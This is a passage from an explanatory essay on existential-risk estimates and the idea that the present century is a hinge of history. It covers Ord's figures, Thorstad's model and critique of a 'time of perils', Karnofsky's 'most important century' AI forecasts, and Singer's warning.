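Climate risk fell partly because the world is no longer on the worst path for emissions. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the extreme outcomes less probable. Nuclear risk rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. On AI, Ord welcomed the new interest from governments and worried about the race between large companies. He was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents pursuing goals, though this is less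 reassuring now that companies run them as agents. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much.

These estimates are one person's judgments. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective" and to read them as orders of magnitude. AI accounts for three-fifths of the total estimated risk, and there was no track record on which to base that estimate.

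Ord's expectation that the period will be short follows fairly directly from his estimate. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and less than a 3% chance of surviving twenty. A risk this high cannot last long, but it could end in extinction as easily as in what Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low.

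### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high estimates of existential risk, like Ord's, usually weaken the case for reducing it. He grants his opponents' ethical assumptions, including the view that more happy lives make the world better, and disputes only the conclusions they draw from the arithmetic.

He begins with a simple model taken from Ord. It assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including the present one, with a combined value of v/r. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries, worth 5v.

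Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of survival rises by fr, so the expected gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future we protect in exact proportion. Halving either a 20% risk or a 2% risk is worth half a century of human life. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only v, the value of one century.

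The model greatly reduces Bostrom's estimate. With a billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk each century, the future after an avoided catastrophe holds five billion lives on average, not 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected fifty lives instead of a hundred million.

Perhaps later centuries will be better than ours, with more people or happier ones. If value grows by v each century, so that the next century is worth 2v and the one after it 3v, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes fv/r, where r is the risk per century. The gain is then smaller when risk is higher. It is 5fv at a risk of 20% and 500fv at 0.2%. The difference is larger if value grows faster. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v at 20% and almost 50,000v at 0.2%.

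Assuming that our efforts have lasting effects doesn't raise their value much either. If every century has the same value v and r is 20%, an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v, because the remaining 18% risk per century would still make early extinction likely.

What does rescue the case, Thorstad finds, is Sagan's time of perils. Let the risk be r for N centuries and then drop to a much lower level s. The gain from cutting this century's risk by f is

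fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit within the dangerous period, and it never exceeds fv. The part after it is the improved chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a 20% risk for three centuries and 0.01% afterwards, the two parts come to about 0.5fv and 1,280fv, so the action is worth about 1,280 times the fv it was worth under constant risk.

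| Length of the dangerous period, at 20% risk per century | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 13fv | 128fv | 1,280fv |
| 10 centuries | 3.6fv | 28fv | 269fv |
| 20 centuries | 1.3fv | 3.9fv | 30fv |

The period of danger must therefore be short, and the risk afterwards must be extremely low. If the danger lasts only three centuries and the risk per century then falls from 20% to 1%, which most people would regard as a triumph, the gain is still only 13fv.

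The formula also limits Thorstad's claim about pessimism. If the danger lasts three centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the gain is about 98fv when the present risk is 1% and 1,280fv when it is 20%. Over a short enough period, a higher present risk makes the effort more valuable, as common sense suggests. Ord's high estimate weakens his case only if he is wrong about the later risk.

### Why the risk might fall

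Parfit's hope of safety in space looks even weaker on Ord's figures, in which natural disasters account for less than a thousandth of the total risk. Thorstad thinks that people who could design a disease to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached them, but they are many millennia away, and the table shows that a long wait shrinks the gain.

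Sagan and Ord put more hope in wisdom. Ord treats humanity as a single agent still in its infancy, which may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity should become wiser soon or how this would cut the risk by so much. He takes unity as a test case. A country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about 5% of the victims, so a world government would care at most twenty times as much, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000. The comparison is rough, because caring twenty times as much could cut the risk by more than a factor of twenty, but Ord offers no better one.

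Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more specific, economic argument. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. In his model the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but he notes that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas Ord's largest risks come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also be used to cause an impact. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but those who worry about existential risk complain that governments neglect it.

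Thorstad's case against a time of perils is therefore mainly that nobody has argued well for one. Thorstad calls the arguments inconclusive in the paper, but goes further in a blog post with the same title, calling the hypothesis "unlikely to be true". Finding fault with the arguments for the hypothesis is not enough to support that stronger claim.

He also leaves out the argument from AI, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that superintelligence could reduce other risks by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that AI does not fit a model in which the same risk returns every century, because either superintelligence is impossible or we face the transition to it only once, and if we survive, that danger is over.

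This is a good objection to a constant r, but it is not enough on its own. Without AI, Ord's estimate would still be roughly 7% per century. If the risk fell from one in six to 7% after this century and stayed there, the gain would be only about 2.4fv. A superintelligence would also have to permanently suppress engineered diseases and every other risk, as acknowledged in the reply. A power able to do that could itself be the catastrophe. Bostrom warned in 2013 that worldwide surveillance strong enough to prevent every dangerous act would create a serious risk of lasting repression. Still, AI is the only proposed cause that might lower the risk quickly and far enough, and Ord thinks it is also the greatest present danger.

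In an online discussion of his argument, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. But if we assume three centuries with a 20% risk in each, followed by Parfit's billion safe years on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of this scenario would add only about 1.3fv, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would add 1,280fv. We get an astronomical result from one in a million only if we assume the much larger futures of *Astronomical Waste* and let very small chances of them decide what we do. Someone who accepts that could spend heavily on preventing extinction while thinking it very unlikely that the next few centuries are the hinge of history.

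## Karnofsky's "most important century" (2021)

Holden Karnofsky rests his version of the claim almost entirely on AI, which Thorstad left out of his case against a time of perils. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2021, when he was co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he published *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. Parfit had written about "the next few centuries" and about science and technology in general, whereas Karnofsky writes about the 21st century and one kind of AI, which he thinks will probably exist before the century ends.

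Karnofsky does not seem to have got the idea from Parfit. In the acknowledgements to *The "most important century" blog post series*, he claims little or no originality. He credits years of discussion, especially with the researchers Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and the influence of Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but does not mention Parfit there. He brings the hinge of history into the series through MacAskill's paper, which he cites because it comes close to the doubt that had held him back for years.

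### From the galaxy to this century

Karnofsky begins by arguing that every view of humanity's long-run future is "wild". If our descendants start to settle the galaxy this century, we live at the beginning of the short period in which it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. A more cautious person might expect this to take another 100,000 years, but the difference is too small to see on a chart of the galaxy's history. Anyone who thinks it will never happen needs a reason, such as certain extinction or a permanent limit on technology. Karnofsky puts the probability that at least one such reason is true at more than 50%, but he thinks it would be strange to call this overwhelmingly likely.

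This argument picks out an era, not a century. Karnofsky grants that the slower timetable is less urgent for our generation.

Karnofsky's argument about economic growth narrows the period to about eighty centuries. Like MacAskill, he argues that growth of 2% a year cannot last more than about 8,200 years, because the galaxy has too few atoms to support it. Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner.

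Some readers objected that people might keep finding more valuable things to do with the same atoms. Karnofsky replied by imagining a year in which every second is worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying such a year, 2% growth would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he put ten times too many seconds in a year, but the slip makes little difference.)

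As MacAskill had objected, a limit so far off does not single out our century. For that, Karnofsky needs AI.

### Why AI could speed up progress

Karnofsky argues that economic growth accelerated for most of history because more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. This feedback loop ended about two centuries ago, when people who grew richer began to have fewer children. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to thousands of years of economic data and found that, if the earlier acceleration resumed, output would become infinite this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean that output would grow as fast as possible until it reached physical limits.

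Researchers disagree about whether the data show a steady acceleration or a few separate jumps, such as the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. Karnofsky replies that the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed separate jumps, also found that the economy could start growing much faster within about a century. But Hanson had very few jumps to work from, and Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the next one to follow the same pattern.

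AI could restore the loop because people can copy software much faster than they can raise children. Karnofsky uses the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and it would not have to do everything a person can. If such systems could also design better and cheaper versions of themselves, he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month.

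One result might be what Karnofsky calls digital people, computer simulations as detailed and conscious as we are. They could think faster than humans and live anywhere computers can run, which would make settling space much easier. They also wouldn't have to age or die. Whoever controlled their virtual environment could program that environment to reset whenever a ruler lost power or a new religion spread. This is Karnofsky's main example of value lock-in, and it shows how decisions made in one century could last for billions of years. He finds this possibility frightening, although people could use the same methods to protect human rights permanently.

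### The forecasts

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of AI like PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied most on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated what it would cost to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. He also used a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and a report in which Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy considered only how long and how hard people had been trying to build AI.

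| Source of estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Cotra's training costs | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Grace's survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Davidson's minimal-information estimate | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey adds less support than it appears to. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was about 2061. They asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, which should follow soon afterwards, but the median answer was about 2138. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had not thought very hard about it. He also thought Cotra's method was probably wrong to treat computing power as the main obstacle. He used her report to judge which dates would be surprising,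 not to find the most likely year.

### Two meanings of "most important"

In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes two claims and estimates the probability of each if AI like PASTA arrives this century. He gives at least 50% to the claim that this century is the most important for humanity, because it is our best chance to influence a future in which people like us are no longer the main force in the world. He gives at least 25% to the bolder claim that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because it fixes the values of a civilisation that lasts for billions of years.

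Multiplying by the two-thirds chance that such AI arrives gives about 33% for the claim about humanity and 17% for the claim about all intelligent life. Karnofsky summarizes the probability as 15–30%. On his figures, the series title is more likely false than true. He says he chose the phrase mainly as a wake-up call and would still think the series was right in an important way if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

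The claim about humanity is also weaker than it sounds, because a century could be our last chance to shape what replaces us and still matter less than a later one in which our successors make larger choices. Karnofsky says that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees, and that a digital person in 2080 might believe they were living in the most important decade.

To answer MacAskill's argument from a tiny prior, Karnofsky supposes that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin within the next 100,000 years. The chance that it begins in any given century is then, on average, 1 in 1,000. His estimate of 15–30% is still 150 to 300 times higher, and he needs the evidence about AI to justify the difference. He adds that some people presumably do live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny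 it. But a rule that misleads people in one century and is right in all the others may still be a good rule, unless that one mistake does great harm, as Karnofsky thinks it would.

### Two weak points he admits

In October 2021 Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, about what he considered the greatest weakness in the series. If AI could do 99% of the work of science, the remaining 1% might slow everything down. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them and then wait for regulators. Even a system that could do everything would have to wait for slow experiments to finish.

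He replied that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. It might only need to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply the energy and materials to build more of them. He conceded that he had not shown in detail how this would work.

The following month, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Past rulers failed to keep their societies unchanged for ever because they died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not watch everyone, and droughts and other natural events upset their plans. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove all of these obstacles. A critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, raised competition as an obstacle that technology might not remove, because a government with complete control at home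 could still lose a war.

Karnofsky offers several ways competition might end. Whoever built PASTA a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in technology. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might prove much easier to defend than to attack. He gives little evidence for any of these possibilities.

His more general argument is that a society without lock-in can adopt it later and may then never get out. If the chance of adopting it were only 1% per century, a society would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 500 centuries. This is a good reason to expect lock-in eventually, but not to expect it before 2100. Karnofsky answers that digital people might think and act so quickly that a great deal of history could fit into a few decades, but this again depends on the forecast about AI.

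He also argues that this century might still be the most important if the future stays open and unpredictable, because this would be the century when people prevented lock-in. That holds only if they prevented it permanently. Otherwise people in some later century would face the same choice, and their choice might be the one that lasted.

If lock-in turns out to be impossible, the claim about all intelligent life loses its main support, but the claim about humanity still stands. Karnofsky says he cares more about drawing attention to a neglected danger than about whether the title is true.

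### Singer's warning

The philosopher Peter Singer connected Karnofsky with Parfit in an October 2021 essay for Project Syndicate, which Common Dreams (2021) republished. Singer quotes Parfit's sentence about the hinge of history and notes that both writers were thinking of technologies that could let our descendants spread through the galaxy. He accepts that our choices might affect billions of stars, but he objects because of what people might do if they believed it.

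Singer writes that concern for the very long run can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and seem to justify almost anything that improves our chances of survival. He notes that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis did the same with the goal of a thousand-year Reich. He does not accuse current writers on the hinge of history of condoning atrocities, but adds that Marx did not foresee what others would do in his name either. Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the long-run future as almost anything else, and is worth doing even if we do not live at the hinge.

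The historical examples show that the belief can be dangerous, but it could still be true. Singer's practical advice is harder to assess. If Karnofsky is right that a few companies and governments may soon build the decisive technology, better schools will probably take too long to affect how they build it. But Karnofsky finds it hard to say what would help. Some people want to slow AI down so that researchers have time to make it safe, while others want to speed it up in whichever country or company they trust most, and each group may think the other is doing harm. Karnofsky leans towards caution and says that even a trillion dollars would not buy safety at present.

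In his response to the opening post, Singer wrote that Karnofsky drew no ethical conclusion beyond taking the stakes seriously. Karnofsky makes recommendations later in the series, including research on making AI safe and work towards governments with "better, more inclusive values". Singer could support most of these, although Karnofsky would put far more of the effort into AI.

### The forecast in late 2026

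AI has since moved quickly towards what Karnofsky described. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, do part of those companies' research and prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. In 2021 he had little sympathy for estimates above 50% for PASTA by 2036, because every argument he had heard for so early a date depended on several uncertain things going right. Such estimates are much easier to defend now, and his own estimate of a 50% chance by 2060 looks too cautious.

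This progress does not yet resolve his worry about the last 1%. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer immediately. A new drug or a new kind of factory has to be tested in the physical world, and the explosive growth he described depends on speeding up at least some such work.

Karnofsky returned to these questions in August 2025 in *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. The topics included whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research and whether scientists have already made the easiest discoveries. A published summary of the episode also mentions the need for careful AI development and pandemic preparation, and describes him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company. He therefore has both a close view of the automation of research and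 a professional stake in it.

By Karnofsky's own figures, faster AI progress can give only limited support to the larger claim. If AI like PASTA were certain to arrive this century, the chance that the century is the most important for humanity would rise from about 33% to 50%, and the chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life would rise from about 17% to 25%. To raise these estimates further, he would need evidence that people will stop being the main force in the world soon after such AI arrives, or that the values of that time will last. A machine that proves theorems is little evidence for either, and no evidence that later centuries will matter less.
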